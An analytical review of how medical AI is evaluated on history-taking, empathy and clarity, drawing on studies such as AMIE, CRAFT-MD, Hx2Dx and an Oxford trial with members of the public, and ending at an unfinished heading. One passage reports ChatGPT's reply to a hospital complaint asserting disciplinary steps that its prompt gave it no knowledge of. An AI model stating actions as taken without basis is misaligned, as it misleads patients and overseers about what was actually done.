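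The specialists rated AMIE significantly higher on all five PACES scales for eliciting a history and on the PCCBP scale for gathering information, which is puzzling if the two sides gathered equally useful information. AMIE's carefully worded questions may have looked more systematic than a physician's "Any other symptoms?" even when they got the same answer. Or AMIE may have obtained more facts that matter for care but don't change the diagnosis, such as which medicines the patient takes, and the swap couldn't detect those. A count of the facts in each transcript would help to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one. The later video study used checklists, and AMIE did better on history-taking there, though that study tested a newer model against different physicians.

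### Complete cases and conversations

Another approach is to compare a model's diagnostic accuracy when it reads a complete written case with its accuracy when it must interview a patient about the same case. The drop in accuracy shows how much the model loses when it has to find the facts itself. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with a test called CRAFT-MD.

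The study used 2,000 written cases from twelve specialties, most taken from questions for the US medical licensing examination. One AI model played the patient, answering in everyday language and giving details only when asked, and another graded the diagnosis. Medical experts checked a sample of the conversations and agreed with the automated grader about 93% of the time.

| What GPT-4 had to work from | Accuracy with four answers to choose from | Accuracy without choices |
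|---|---|---|
| Complete written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Its conversation with the patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| A summary of that conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| The patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

GPT-4 did much better after asking questions than with the opening description alone. But with answer choices, it still scored 19.3 points lower than it had with the complete case. Summarising the conversation in one paragraph recovered 4.2 of those points, which suggests that about a fifth of the loss came from difficulty piecing together scattered answers. Most of the rest probably came from facts that never came up in the conversation. Some of those were examination findings that a patient couldn't easily report, so poor questioning wasn't always the cause.

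The experts also judged whether each model had obtained a complete relevant history, using 180 conversations about skin disease. GPT-4 did so in 71%, LLaMA-2 in 51%, GPT-3.5 in 31% and Mistral in 9%. LLaMA-2 took complete histories more often than GPT-3.5, but across all the cases it diagnosed less accurately after a conversation (31.9% against 46.7%, with answer choices). The history and accuracy results come from different sets of cases, but they suggest that the models would rank differently on history-taking than on diagnosis.

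In Harvard Medical School's *Researchers design a more realistic test to evaluate AI's clinical communication skills*, the senior author Pranav Rajpurkar called it a paradox that models excel in board examinations but struggle with an ordinary doctor's visit. But no physicians interviewed the simulated patients. Dermatologists diagnosed 86% of the skin cases from the written versions with answer choices, and they might also have done worse if they had needed to ask for every fact. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* reports a similar drop in AI performance on neurosurgical board questions, and notes that gathering information is also hard for people.

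### What newer models do

The models tested in CRAFT-MD are now old, but newer ones still lose accuracy in conversation. *MTDiag* (2026), which introduces another set of diagnostic dialogues, cites a 2025 review of 39 medical benchmarks in which models scored up to 90% on knowledge questions and about 45% on diagnostic tasks closer to clinical practice.

*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,000 real cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The model playing the doctor started with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It then had up to 50 turns to question a simulated patient and request examinations and tests. If the original doctors had done a requested test, the model received the actual result. A diagnosis counted as a success if it was correct or in the right category of disease.

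The researchers also did their own transcript swap. GLM 5.3 Flash had the best results in conversation, so they gave its transcripts, without its final diagnoses, to all the models.

| Model | Complete case | Its own consultation | GLM 5.3 Flash's consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
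| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |

GPT-6 Luna was the best at diagnosing from a complete case but ranked only third when it had to investigate the case itself. Every other model improved when given GLM's transcripts, and the weakest improved most. Ravenda and colleagues conclude that the main problem is gathering information, whereas AMIE's developers found that AMIE and the physicians gathered information equally well but differed in how they interpreted it.

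The two results are compatible. AMIE's developers compared it with physicians, while Ravenda and colleagues compared models with one another and with a complete record, which no interviewer would obtain. Their cases were also harder, with many rare diseases, and their simulated patients volunteered nothing. A physician might have lost just as much accuracy under those conditions.

The newer test also measures more than history-taking, because it counts choosing a biopsy or a scan as gathering information. GLM requested far more investigations than any other model. Its transcripts included its own written readings of the images, so the weaker models received some of GLM's interpretation along with the facts. The improvement therefore overstates how much they would gain from better questions alone. Untested larger reasoning models might also lose less.

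### Gaps in the Boston histories

With real patients, AMIE was best at asking about the problem that had brought them in. Evaluators in the Boston clinic study gave it the top rating for this in 97 of 98 chats. Brodeur and colleagues found more gaps in the background history, with unfavourable ratings in two chats for past medical history, one for medication history and four for family history.

The family history figure looks worse when chats without a score are excluded. Of the 98 chats, 55 received a score, and seven of those (13%) got a neutral or unfavourable one. In the other 43, evaluators chose an option that covers "cannot rate", "does not apply" and "did not perform this", and the researchers report that the evaluators considered the omission acceptable. Leaving out family history is often sensible, for example when someone has a sprained ankle. But the option combines questions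 that weren't needed with questions AMIE didn't ask, so an omission that the evaluators excuse doesn't lower the score.

Real patients also have no script, so an evaluator reading the chat can't be sure what AMIE missed. If a patient forgot to mention a past blood clot and AMIE didn't ask, the transcript might still look complete. AMIE had no access to the patients' medical records, where the doctor might find the clot. Checking the history AMIE took against those records and the doctor's own notes would give a better count of what it missed.

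Brodeur and colleagues also tracked AMIE's list of possible diagnoses turn by turn. The list became more accurate during the 55 chats where its first choice proved correct, but in the others it was about as accurate at the end as at the start. Some of this difference is inevitable because the researchers grouped the chats by outcome. However, AMIE's stated confidence rose in both groups, so it was a poor guide to whether AMIE had asked the right questions.

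### Patients who are hard to interview

To test AMIE with more difficult patients, its developers had an AI play the patient in each of the 159 typed-chat cases with seven different personalities. According to the supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, AMIE diagnosed chatty patients who kept changing the subject, and worriers who asked about unlikely diseases, about as accurately as ordinary patients. It was moderately less accurate with those who exaggerated symptoms to get a full check-up, those who took offence at questions, and those who were angry and rude.

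Accuracy fell most with patients who spoke poor English. The paper calls this low English literacy, but the instructions describe someone who arrived in the United States a couple of weeks ago and can't explain the problem properly in English. The test doesn't cover native speakers who read poorly, who might struggle with AMIE's long replies. It also required the patient to use English, although a clinic could use an interpreter and an LLM might be able to switch languages. No physicians interviewed these simulated patients, so the test can't show whether AMIE copes worse than they would. The Boston study can't show this either, because it admitted only patients whose main language was English.

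Rambling seems to be a smaller problem. The physicians who supervised the Boston chats said AMIE could steer a patient's unfocused story back to the important details. They also said older patients often needed a long time because they typed slowly and had long medication lists and complicated histories.

None of the seven personalities was instructed to hide a symptom when asked about it directly. The patients in CRAFT-MD and Hx2Dx said little, but they answered questions honestly. A real patient might deny drinking heavily, and a doctor might notice some hesitation and return to the subject later. Typed chat hides most such signs. Doubts about confidentiality gave the Boston patients a reason to hold things back, although Brodeur and colleagues also cite interviews in which some patients trusted a chatbot more because it did not judge them.

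Some patients give one reason for a visit but want to discuss another. Two people who began a chat in Boston did this. One conversation turned out to be about pregnancy and the other about mental health, so the study excluded both. Asking whether there is anything else matters most with such patients, but the published ratings don't include these two.

### The cost of asking too much

A doctor could score higher on most checklists by asking about everything. AMIE's developers tried to prevent this in training by having an AI critic discourage repetitive questioning and limit each reply to one or two questions. Johri and colleagues found a practical reason for such a limit. When their simulated patient gave incomplete answers, the model had usually asked several questions at once.

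The length of an interview is a poor measure of its quality. In the test by Ravenda and colleagues, consultations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than successful ones, and for most models they were slightly longer. This doesn't prove that the extra questions did harm, because difficult cases probably need more of them.

Unnecessary questions can also produce false alarms. Suppose a doctor asks a healthy person about ten warning symptoms, and each question has a 5% chance of a misleading "yes". If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Each false alarm might lead to a blood test, a scan or a week of worry. Primary care physicians see many people with no serious disease, so the total harm could be large even if every question seems reasonable.

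The shortened AMIE conversations measured only when the diagnosis became clear, so they do not show that doctors should stop after ten turns. A doctor may still need to ask about allergies, medicines, the patient's fears, and whether someone is at home to help. A fairer score would deduct points for questions whose answers could not change the patient's care, though the case writers would first have to agree on which questions those were.

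## Measuring empathy

Raters can check a medical history against the facts of the case, but they have no comparable reference for empathy. Most studies ask raters a single question, such as how empathic a reply was, and let them decide what the word means. On such questions, AI has usually scored higher than clinicians when both reply in writing. It is harder to tell what raters noticed in the AI's replies and why they preferred them.

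### Understanding, sharing, concern and action

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) divides empathy into three parts. Perspective taking means working out what another person thinks and feels. Experience sharing means feeling some of the same emotions. Empathic concern, or compassion, means caring about the person's suffering and wanting to relieve it. In medicine, acting on that concern is a useful fourth part, since patients usually want the doctor to do something. The table applies all four parts to the woman with the two-week headache, whose sister died of a brain tumour.

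| Part of empathy | What the doctor does | What a transcript can show |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Works out that she fears a tumour | Whether the doctor names the fear, and whether it is the right one |
| Sharing | Feels some of her dread | Nothing a rater can verify |
| Expressing concern | Says the headache must remind her of her sister | The words, but not the tone or the motive |
| Acting | Arranges tests quickly and rings her with the result | The promise, but not whether anyone keeps it |

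A rating based on a transcript therefore mostly measures expressed concern, and gives some evidence of understanding. Raters can also give credit for action that never happened. *Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution* (Yong, Tung and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from a Singapore hospital, where a patient had complained about a rude member of staff. ChatGPT's reply said that the hospital had alerted the clinic manager and counselled the staff member, and that her conduct would count in her annual review. The published prompt contained only the complaint. The hospital's own reply describes much the same steps, so ChatGPT either guessed them or had information that the paper doesn't mention. Raters saw only the text, so they couldn't have told a real step from an invented one.

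Few studies score the parts of empathy separately. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* did so for replies to readers of a newspaper advice column, which 43 licensed mental health clinicians rated without knowing who had written them. On five-point scales, the AI averaged 3.45 for emotional empathy and the experts 3.05. The scores were 3.66 and 3.27 for motivational empathy, and 3.67 and 3.39 for cognitive empathy, or understanding. Only the differences in emotional and motivational empathy were statistically significant, but all three were similar in size, and the study was too small to show whether the AI's advantage was smaller for cognitive empathy.

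Raters may also disagree about what empathy is. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) cites research in which laypeople tended to define a clinician's empathy by the quality of the relationship, while physicians gave more weight to their own emotional experience. If so, a physician and a patient who both give a reply 4 out of 5 may be rating different things.

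### The 2023 comparison on Reddit

Many later studies cite or copy the design of *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers drew 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators check their credentials. For each question, they took a physician's reply and had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write another. Three health professionals from a team of five rated each pair without being told which was which.

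ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.65 out of 5 for empathy, and the physicians' averaged 2.15. The raters gave an average of 4 or more to 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies but only 4.6% of the physicians'. They judged ChatGPT's reply better overall in 78.6% of 585 evaluations.

One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. Without expressing sympathy, the physician wrote that it sounded as though the person would be fine, advised flushing the eye after any such accident, and gave the number for poison control. ChatGPT wrote that it was sorry to hear what had happened, explained how to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes, described the symptoms that needed urgent attention, and said that blindness was unlikely. The raters gave ChatGPT 4.67 for empathy and the physician 2.33.

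These physicians were unpaid and writing to strangers on a public forum, so their replies are poor evidence of how they write to their own patients. The five raters were also among the paper's authors. The study is useful mainly as history, since GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but newer models still outscore physicians on the same kind of material. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, from October 2026, assessors rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 above Reddit physicians for empathy. They rejected the statement that a reply was empathetic more often for GPT-5 than for Gemini, so systems of the same generation can differ in how warm they seem.

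### The pooled results

The fifteen studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed resemble the Reddit comparison, but vary in who wrote and judged the replies. The human writers were mostly physicians, though some studies used nurses, therapists or hospital staff who deal with complaints. Seven studies took their questions from emails or messages in medical records, and six took them from public forums. The raters included health professionals, students, laypeople, and patients standing in for the person who had asked.

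Thirteen of the studies favoured AI, and the pooled standardised mean difference of 0.87 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. To turn this into a probability, suppose that AI and human scores each follow a normal curve with the same spread, and pick one reply of each kind at random. The AI's score will be higher by 0.87 spreads on average. Because both scores vary, the difference between them has a spread √2 times as large as either one alone. The chance that the AI's reply scores higher is therefore

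Φ(0.87 / √2) = Φ(0.615) ≈ 0.73

where Φ gives the proportion of a normal curve that lies below a given value. The human reply would score higher in the remaining 27% of pairs. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to about 65% and 80%. Most of the studies used five-point scales, on which real replies often tie, so the 73% is a way to picture the size of the lead rather than a count of wins.

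Individual results also varied widely around the average, from −0.99, favouring dermatologists, to 2.08, favouring ChatGPT's answers to complaints. In the review, I², the share of this variation that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, was 97%. The pooled lead in the nine studies of GPT-4 was 1.03, but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that another similar study could find anything from no lead to a lead of about 2.1.

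Some differences between the studies may help explain their results. Clinicians replied to their own patients with access to their records in only two studies, and the results were 0.48 and −0.99, both well below the average. Only one study used a validated scale, the CARE measure, and its result of 0.15 was the smallest that favoured AI. Other explanations are possible in each case. For example, the dermatologists were compared with the older GPT-3.5, and CARE's questions about a whole consultation are poorly suited to a single written reply. Still, AI's largest leads came from settings where the human writer had little reason to know or care who was asking.

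In the other study that favoured humans, researchers instead measured empathy by counting statements of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in online dermatology conversations. The clinicians made more of these statements overall, but the AI, Med-PaLM 2, made more that expressed compassion. Nobody had instructed Med-PaLM 2 to sound empathic.

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, 2026) reports a slightly larger pooled lead of 1.02 (confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). Three of its four studies are also in the earlier review, so it isn't independent confirmation. Those three studies' results in the earlier review were 1.44, 0.80 and 0.15. Richter describes the fourth as finding almost no difference, with scores of 3.98 and 3.95 out of 5. A plain average of the four would be about 0.6, and it's hard to see how any ordinary weighting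 could raise it to 1.02.

In the fourth study, on inflammatory bowel disease, ChatGPT matched the specialists on most questions, but raters found it less empathic in excerpts from consultations where patient and physician had exchanged several messages. This raises a doubt about ratings of single replies, because a writer can make one reply sound kind without remembering what the patient said earlier. Newer systems may not have this weakness, since AMIE has outscored physicians over whole typed conversations. Google's two video studies reached conflicting results on what happens when physicians can speak.

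### Are longer replies more empathic?

AI replies are usually much longer than physicians'. In the Reddit study, ChatGPT averaged 211 words and the physicians 52. A reader may take length as a sign that the writer cared enough to spend time on the reply. AMIE's developers suspected that its long, structured answers had this effect. In Wenger and colleagues' first experiment, people thought AI replies had taken more effort than human ones, by 0.61 points on a five-point scale. In their second, replies that seemed to have taken more effort also seemed more empathic.

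The complaints study by Yong and colleagues allows a rough test of whether longer replies are rated as more empathetic. GPT-4 and the hospital's patient relations staff each answered 19 real complaints, and 188 people, most of them health care workers, rated the replies out of 10. GPT-4's replies averaged 238 words and had a median empathy score of 8, while the staff's averaged 76 words and had a median of 4. Across all the replies, each extra word was associated with a rise of 0.019 points for empathy, 0.017 for both quality and satisfaction, and 0.015 for appropriateness.

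At those rates, 162 extra words would predict a lead of 3.1 points (162 × 0.019) for empathy, where the actual gap was 4, and 2.4 points for appropriateness, where it was 3. Length seems at first to explain most of ChatGPT's advantage.

But the calculation is partly circular. ChatGPT wrote nearly all the long replies and also got the higher scores, so fitting one slope to all the replies attributes to length anything else that ChatGPT did better. When the researchers looked at each group separately, longer replies scored higher only among the staff's, while ChatGPT's scores stayed high whatever the length. Yong and colleagues suggest that a reply needs a certain minimum length, beyond which extra words add little. That would fit both results, since the staff's replies were often below the minimum and ChatGPT's rarely were.

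They also ran a mediation analysis to estimate how much of ChatGPT's lead was due to length. On each of the other three scales, they attributed about 0.7 or 0.8 points to length, roughly a quarter of the lead. They report no such estimate for empathy.

Only one staff reply, at 195 words, was about as long as ChatGPT's. Its median empathy score was 6, which is 2 points above the staff's overall median and 2 below ChatGPT's reply to the same complaint. Length may not be the reason it scored above the staff median, because the two staff replies to complaints about disrespect also had medians of 6, and one of them, the reply about the rude staff member, was only about 95 words long.

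Other studies don't settle the matter either. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, described by Howcroft and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote both full and brief replies. Medical students rated the full replies significantly more empathic than the clinicians' replies, but the difference between the brief replies and the clinicians' was not significant (*P* = 0.125). The study used so few questions that it could easily have missed a real difference.

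Ayers and colleagues found that longer physician replies did better against ChatGPT's. Raters preferred ChatGPT in 78.6% of all evaluations but in only 62.0% of those involving the longest quarter of physician replies. That quarter included replies as short as about 62 words, while three-quarters of ChatGPT's replies had at least 168. The researchers did not compare replies of equal length.

Patients can find an answer too long as well as too short. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated the length of answers to questions about weight-loss surgery on a scale where 3 was ideal. The physicians' answers averaged 2.4, which is too short, and the AI's averaged 3.4, which is slightly too long. The patients gave the AI 4.1 for empathy and the physicians 3.2.

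An analysis that removes the effect of length may also remove some of the empathy, because a doctor can't easily validate a patient's feelings, refer to details the patient has given and encourage follow-up in 20 words. Ruben and colleagues had research assistants score 65 pairs of the Reddit replies for thirteen features without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT's replies did more of all three, and the largest difference was that the physicians seemed more hurried.

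The complaints study therefore leaves open whether length caused ChatGPT's lead. A better experiment would have both physicians and an AI write replies of 50 and 200 words, with the length of each reply assigned at random. If the AI still led at both lengths, its wording would be the more likely explanation.

### Physicians' working conditions

In *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, Howick (2025), a co-author of the review by Howcroft and colleagues, blames the physicians' low scores on their jobs. Howick writes that doctors spend about a third of their time on paperwork and electronic records and must follow set protocols, so health systems have in effect made them work like machines. At least a third of GPs worldwide report burnout, as do over 60% of doctors in some specialties, and exhausted doctors find it hard to be empathic.

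This argument is plausible, and it fits the finding that physicians' replies seemed hurried. But the reviewed studies weren't designed to test it. The Reddit physicians were volunteers who could choose which questions to answer, and the staff who replied to the Singapore complaints weren't physicians. Researchers could test the argument by having the same doctors answer similar messages during a normal clinic and again in protected time. Howick also overstates the quality of the evidence by saying that raters used validated tools, when raters in fourteen of the fifteen studies did not.

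Even if Howick is right, the scores are accurate for patients who write to an overworked doctor today. The argument matters more for deciding how to respond to the scores. A hospital could give patients a chatbot or, as Howick recommends, give doctors more time and use AI for the paperwork.

Doctors could also revise AI drafts. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared explanations for end-of-life care in intensive care. By the study's estimates, health professionals would give an empathy score of 4 or more to 85.2% of the AI drafts that physicians had revised, against 43.0% of explanations by physicians alone and 42.1% of those by AI alone. The study used written scenarios at a single hospital, so it can't show how grieving families would respond.

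### When readers learn that an AI wrote the reply

Most of these studies hid who wrote the text, but patients will often know. To isolate the effect of knowing, researchers show people the same text and change only the stated author.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, tested whether people find medical advice less empathic when they think AI was involved. They used answers to four medical questions, on subjects such as giving up smoking and having a colonoscopy. In their first experiment, 1,050 people read identical advice that supposedly came from a physician, an AI, or a physician working with AI. Those who thought it came from a physician alone rated it more empathic than those who thought it came from an AI, by 0.27 standard deviations. Adding a physician to the AI label made no difference. In a second experiment,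 with 1,230 people representative of the UK population, the results were similar, and people were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI was involved.

Ruben and colleagues varied both the reply and its stated author. Each of their 1,454 participants imagined being the patient and read one of the Reddit replies, labelled with either its true author or a false one. The table shows the average empathy ratings out of 5.

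| Who really wrote the reply | Readers told it was a physician | Readers told it was a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| A physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Readers rated ChatGPT's responses 0.35 points lower, and the physicians' 0.25 points lower, when the responses were labelled as a chatbot's. With the same label on both, ChatGPT's responses scored about a point higher than the physicians'. ChatGPT still led by 3.30 to 2.58 when both were labelled correctly.

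The exact sizes should be read with some caution. The paper elsewhere gives ChatGPT an overall average of 3.25, which is lower than both of the figures it should combine. The researchers also excluded anyone who couldn't correctly identify the reply's stated author, and ended with about twice as many people in the physician-label groups as in the chatbot-label groups. If people who disbelieved the chatbot label were more likely to be excluded, the remaining groups might not be comparable.

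In an earlier experiment, people described a difficult situation of their own and rated a reply written for them. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that AI replies made them feel more heard than human ones overall, but that the two did equally well when labelled accurately. An AI label may matter more to someone who has just confided in the writer than to someone judging a stranger's message. Still, the label fairly consistently lowers ratings. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* cites nine studies with 6,282 participants in which people found the same AI-written support more empathic if they thought a human had written it.

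The penalty extends to doctors who use AI for other tasks. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated an imaginary physician 4.00 for empathy when AI wasn't mentioned, 3.80 when the physician used it for administration and 3.72 when the physician used it to help with treatment. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, from October 2026, found that family doctors who advertised that they used AI seemed less warm than those who advertised that they never did. The effect was stronger among younger people, so it may not fade as a generation used to AI grows older.

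Raters in blinded studies may still recognise AI's replies. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared advice about medicines, evaluators correctly identified the chatbot's replies in 98.6% to 100% of cases. If raters who recognise AI mark it down much as they do when told that AI wrote the reply, the blinded studies understate AI's lead based on wording alone.

### Does simulated empathy count?

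Some critics think it makes no sense to compare AI with physicians on empathy. As Wenger and colleagues describe the objection, an AI has no emotional experience, so it can't share a patient's fear, and it has no motive of its own to relieve that fear. On this view, the AI's sympathy is fake and arguably deceptive, and a high score shows only that it can imitate empathy.

Others reply that what matters is how the patient feels. If the words leave the patient feeling understood and comforted, they have served much of empathy's purpose, whatever produced them. AI has some practical advantages, because it doesn't tire of distressed people and is available to anyone at any hour. Medicine already accepts expressed empathy from humans. An OSCE examiner scores what the candidate says and does, so a student whose attention is elsewhere can still get the mark for saying the right thing.

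However, the comparison with students has a weakness because, as the AI co-clinician study suggested, a good manner is better evidence of other skills in a person than in an AI. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* cites a related distinction by the philosopher Kreitmair between expressing empathy and the mutual recognition and responsibility that belong to a clinical relationship. A transcript can provide evidence of expressed empathy without providing evidence of that recognition and responsibility.

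There is little evidence on whether patients benefit from an AI's expressed empathy. The trials that found small improvements in pain and anxiety involved training human practitioners, and patients may respond to kind words because they believe that someone means them. The label experiments support this to some extent, since the same words seem less empathic when they are labelled as an AI's. However, *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites an experiment in which people benefited emotionally from a 25-minute conversation about their feelings whether they thought they were talking to a human or an AI. This suggests that believing a person means the words isn't essential, although the benefit may have come from talking rather than from anything the listener said.

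In three experiments by Wenger and colleagues, participants imagined situations such as losing a parent and chose whether to receive a reply from a human or an AI, knowing that the replies were labelled truthfully. They chose the human 57%, 58% and 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies as more empathetic, by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment. In the third, where the human replies came from people selected for their skill, including trained crisis responders, the AI's lead shrank to 0.18 points. People seem to want something from a human that these ratings don't capture, and the AI's lead depends heavily on which humans it is compared with.

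Howick lists kinds of care that AI can't provide, such as holding a frightened child's hand or sitting in silence with a dying patient. Some of these limits come from chat rather than from AI, since a doctor who sends a message can't hold anyone's hand either. In a written reply, expressed concern is much of what any writer can offer, so there is a good case for scoring the words without asking whether the writer feels the concern.

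That argument is weaker for a whole course of care. The woman with the headache needs someone to notice if she misses her blood test and to phone her. An AI could send a reminder, but a score for the warmth of its first reply doesn't show whether it would.

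## Measuring clarity

Researchers can check clarity more directly than empathy, because they can ask patients what they understood and see what the patients do next. Few studies of medical AI have done this. Most ask an expert to rate how clear an explanation was, or use a readability formula, which estimates how hard a text is from the length of its words and sentences. An explanation can score well on both measures and still leave the patient unsure whether to go to hospital.

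### What a readability formula counts

A common choice in studies of medical text is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Suppose the doctor of the woman with the two-week headache writes the plan down for her. The table shows three ways to do it.

| Version | Text | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Grade |
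|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | You may have temporal arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness. Take the prednisolone today, and go to the emergency department immediately if your vision deteriorates. | 30 | 2 | 61 | 14.3 |
| Plain | An artery in your head may be swollen. This could make you go blind for good. Take the steroid tablets today. If your sight gets worse, go to the emergency department at once. | 33 | 4 | 44 | 3.4 |
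| Plain but wrong | An artery in your head may be swollen. Take the steroid tablets today. If your sight gets worse, lie down and rest. | 22 | 3 | 28 | 2.3 |

The plain version's grade is 0.39 × (33 / 4) + 11.8 × (44 / 33) − 15.59, or about 3.4. A child of eight or nine should be able to read it, while the technical version requires a couple of years at university. The plain version omits little except the names of the disease and the drug, although the patient might need those to tell another doctor. The wrong version leaves out the risk of blindness and advises rest when the patient should go to hospital, yet its grade rates it the easiest to read. Shuffling the words within each sentence would make the text meaningless without changing any of the grades.

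The formula can also misrate the difficulty of single words. "Emergency" raises the grade because it has four syllables, though nearly every adult knows it, while "node" and "graft" count as easy because they are short.

The American Medical Association recommends a sixth-grade reading level for patient materials. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a May 2026 review of 31 studies, found that LLMs reliably made text more readable but did not consistently reach that level. GPT-4 wasn't always better than GPT-3.5 at hitting a chosen grade. How well a model hits a grade may not matter much, since leaving out a warning can also lower the grade.

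### Why physicians misjudge clarity

A physician who reads an explanation already knows what it is meant to convey, so the physician can fill in a missing step without noticing. Terms such as "inflammatory markers" also seem ordinary. Some words mean different things to doctors and patients. A doctor uses "acute" for something that came on suddenly, but a patient may take it to mean severe. A patient who hears that a tumour is "progressing" may think this is good news.

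This is a reason to be cautious about AMIE's lead in explaining things clearly over video, which was based on physicians' evaluations. Patient actors would be hard to rely on instead, because those in the co-clinician study barely agreed on which doctor explained things most clearly.

In a small experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written as a patient might ask them. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness. The laypeople liked all three about equally. The two groups were evidently responding to different things, so one group's ratings can't replace the other's. The laypeople were also unusually easy to explain things to, since their average age was about 25 and all of them were students or graduates.

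Asking patients whether an explanation was clear has its own weakness, because people who have misunderstood usually don't know it. If the woman with the headache thinks only total blindness counts as her sight getting worse, she will still say the explanation was clear.

### Teach-back

With teach-back, the doctor asks the patient to repeat the plan in their own words. Patients may answer yes to "Do you understand?" out of politeness, so the doctor might instead say, "I want to check that I've explained this properly. What are you going to do today, and what would make you go to hospital?" If the patient leaves something out or gets it wrong, the doctor treats that as a fault in the explanation, explains that part again in different words, and asks again.

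Researchers could turn this into a score. Before the consultation, they would list what she needs to know: that her sight is at risk, that she must start the tablets today, that she needs a blood test, and that she should go straight to the emergency department if her vision dims. They would then count how many she mentions in her first answer, before anyone corrects her. The same list would work whether an AI or a physician explained these points.

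A patient might repeat an explanation without understanding it, so a good test would also include a question about a situation that nobody had described to her. For example, what would she do if her sight dimmed for a minute on Sunday and then came back? Asking again a few days later would show how much she remembered.

The scales in AI studies record only whether the doctor checked the patient's understanding, not what the patient got right. Patient actors can't provide that information because they know the script, so it has to come from people who don't already know the answer.

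### Members of the public using a chatbot

The largest published test of this kind is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by Bean, Payne and colleagues in a team led by the University of Oxford. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to respond to medical scenarios as if they were at home. In one, a 20-year-old student has a sudden, very severe headache while out with friends. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and list the medical conditions that had influenced their choice.

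Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the scenarios, supplied the lists of relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant dealt with up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

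The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Named one when talking to a participant | Chose the right course of action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did about as well as the control group at choosing a course of action, but the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

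On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when working alone and about 69% of the time in conversation. This 26-point drop seems to be mostly a failure of history-taking. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants gave only part of the story in their first message, and only seven of them mentioned more symptoms later. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this kind of shortfall the "preformulation gap" and notes that clinicians close it by taking a history.

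Participants often left out a relevant condition that the chatbot had named, which caused a further drop of at least 34 points. More than half of the loss therefore happened at the stage where a clear explanation should have helped. A physician reading those transcripts would see the right condition named and might well rate the explanation as good.

This could have happened even if the chatbots' sentences were easy to read. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were relevant, little better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random. Some of the advice was also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other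 to lie down in a dark room.

The participants weren't ill and received £2.25 for taking part, so they may have read less carefully than worried patients would, though a frightened person might take in even less. The study also had no group who talked to a physician. A doctor on the telephone would probably have asked more questions and told callers where to go for care, but the study can't show how many of them would have understood.

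The researchers then replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients. The simulated patients did much better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results were unrelated to which scenarios real people found difficult. This is a serious problem for clarity tests that use simulated patients, because an LLM playing a confused reader still processes text as an LLM does.

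### Would newer models do better?

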